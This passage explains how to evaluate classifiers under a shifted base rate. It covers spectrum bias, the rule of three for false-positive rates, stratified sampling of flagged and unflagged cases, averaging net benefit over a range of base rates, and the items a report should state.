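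Medical studies that recruit ill and healthy people separately tend to leave out the difficult cases. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold. That figure refers to an odds ratio, so the change in TPR and FPR is smaller than threefold. Dividing the odds ratio by three would take a test from a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 to about 0.84 and 0.16.

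Selecting patients by convenience can also inflate the results. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found that ultrasound had a TPR of 70% for blood clots in the leg. Studies that did not enroll every eligible patient in turn reported 100%, possibly because they left out patients who were difficult to scan.

However, a natural sample contains few positives when the condition is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 random cases include about 10 positives, as few as the matched test had after deletion. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report having to recruit cases and controls separately for a study of school hearing screening because hearing loss was so uncommon. A sensible compromise is to measure the TPR on a large collection of positives, then check whether the result holds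 on a natural sample.

### How many negatives a low false-positive rate needs

A good detector may raise no false alarms during a test, which makes the relative error of the FPR impossible to calculate. The rule of three then gives an upper limit. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent negatives is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

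$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the FPR therefore runs from 0 to about 3/n. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

To show that an FPR is below 0.0001, a tester needs about 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000. The guard model screens traffic in which one message in 10,000 is harmful, so even an FPR of 0.0001 would leave about half of its flags wrong. Showing that at least 90% of its flags are right would take about 280,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

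The negatives must also be independent and come from the traffic the detector will screen. Thirty thousand messages from 50 users, or from a benchmark full of near-duplicates, are weaker evidence than the rule implies.

Checking for false alarms on live traffic takes few labels, because only flagged cases can be false alarms. If a guard flags three of 30,000 messages, a reviewer has to read only those three. Reading only the flagged messages isn't enough to measure the TPR, because any positives the guard missed are among the unflagged ones.

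### Sampling live data and reweighting it

*Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort emails into categories such as travel and invoices. The team wanted to estimate both precision and recall to within five percentage points while paying people to label as few emails as possible.

Their solution is stratified sampling. They divide live emails into flagged and unflagged, draw a random sample from each group, and usually label a larger share of the flagged ones. Then they weight the results back to the groups' true sizes. If f is the share of all emails that the classifier flags, a the share of flagged emails that are positive, and b the share of unflagged emails that are positive, then precision is a and

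$$\text{TPR} = \frac{f\,a}{f\,a+(1-f)\,b} \qquad\qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{f\,(1-a)}{f\,(1-a)+(1-f)(1-b)}$$

In one illustration, a simple random sample of 5,000 emails contained 160 flagged emails, 138 of them positive, and 4,840 unflagged emails, 108 of them positive. This gave a precision of 86.3% ± 5.3 points and a recall of 56.1% ± 6.2 points. Shang and colleagues calculate that, for a classifier with nearly the same precision and recall, a sample of 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would meet the target for both.

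Labelling more of the flagged emails mainly improves the estimate of precision. The estimate of recall improves mostly from knowing f, which the company can count over all its traffic without labels. By their formula, using the true value of f with the original 5,000 emails would reduce the margin for recall to about 4.8 points.

Sampling separately from flagged and unflagged messages is not enough when positives are extremely rare. Suppose a guard flags 10,000 of a million messages, 95 of them harmful. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, the harmful share of the unflagged messages could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three (a 95% upper bound). At that share, the guard would have missed 990 harmful messages, and its TPR would be only 9%.

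Dividing cases more finely by score helps if most missed positives score just below the threshold. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model for finding paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with companies. Its developers divided the paragraphs into ten groups by score, drew 60 from each and reweighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with this method, while the spread of the precision estimates fell only from 0.045 to 0.036.

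Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favour suspicious cases within each group. On handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, their method used 100 labels and reduced the mean squared error of the estimated overall error rate about ninefold compared with random sampling. On breast cancer data, favouring suspicious cases without grouping was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On another set of digits, grouping made the results worse. The gains depend on how well the scores predict errors, which is hard to know before labelling.

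All of these methods require knowing each case's chance of selection. In a review queue that favours high scores, like the satellite service's, that chance is unknown unless someone records how cases are selected.

### Averaging over a range of base rates

A hospital may know only that a disease affects between 0.1% and 10% of its future patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a single score for this situation. The evaluator chooses the lowest and highest plausible base rates and decides how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At each base rate in the range, the method corrects the probabilities with the odds formula, applies the threshold implied by that ratio and calculates the net benefit. It then averages the net benefits, with equal weight on equal steps in the log-odds of the base rate. For a range from 0.01% to 1%, about half of the weight falls below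 0.1%.

The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every base rate, because each case switches from unflagged to flagged at a single base rate. For the bank, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, so a payment that looks equally typical of both classes, with a balanced score of 0.5, switches at a base rate of about 1%. If the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, payments with balanced scores above 0.91 are always flagged and those below 0.08 never are. Differences among scores beyond either limit don't affect decisions, so the method clips scores to these limits. The average then reduces to a version of the logarithmic loss, a standard measure of probability forecasts.

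Unlike an average over all base rates, the score leaves out implausible ones. It also penalises poor calibration, which AUROC does not. In the paper's example, which predicts deaths in intensive care, AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. At equal base rates, however, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients because the model's probabilities were badly miscalibrated. According to the paper, this public sample is too small to support general conclusions.

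The score assumes label shift, so it would not reflect the losses that Kaya and colleagues found. It also assumes that each hospital knows its own base rate and corrects the probabilities accordingly. A hospital that uses the original probabilities may do worse than the score suggests. The cost ratio has to stay fixed because letting it vary makes the formulas hard to interpret.

Averaging over a range of base rates adds little for a detector with a fixed threshold. Its expected cost changes linearly with the base rate, so the average equals the cost at a single base rate (about 2.2% for the bank's range). The method is more useful for comparing probabilities that people will correct and apply in different places.

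When the costs are less certain than the base rate, an evaluator can average over thresholds instead. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) provides a Brier score restricted to a plausible range of thresholds, with software to calculate it. The paper also reports that papers at three machine learning conferences mostly evaluated classifiers at a fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-ranked cases.

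### What a report should state

A report on a classifier meant for a different base rate should give:

- The training, test and deployment base rates. The deployment rate needs a source and a plausible range, and the report should say whether anyone resampled the test data.
- The TPR and FPR at the threshold that people will use, with confidence intervals and the number of cases behind each.
- Precision across the plausible base rates, with its uncertainty. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting it with base rates on a logarithmic axis. *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease* sets a demanding standard, under which the share of correct results must be above 95% for both positive and negative results, with lower confidence bounds above 90%, over the whole range.
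- Calibration before and after correction for the base rate. The analyst should weight the test cases to the deployment base rate, since otherwise a correct adjustment can look like an error. It is also worth repeating the correction with slightly wrong base rates, as Godau and colleagues did by drawing each class's share from a normal distribution around the true one.
- Results on a later natural sample that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold, with an account of how its cases were selected. The report should set them beside the forecast from held-out data, as the developers of the internal-wave classifier did.
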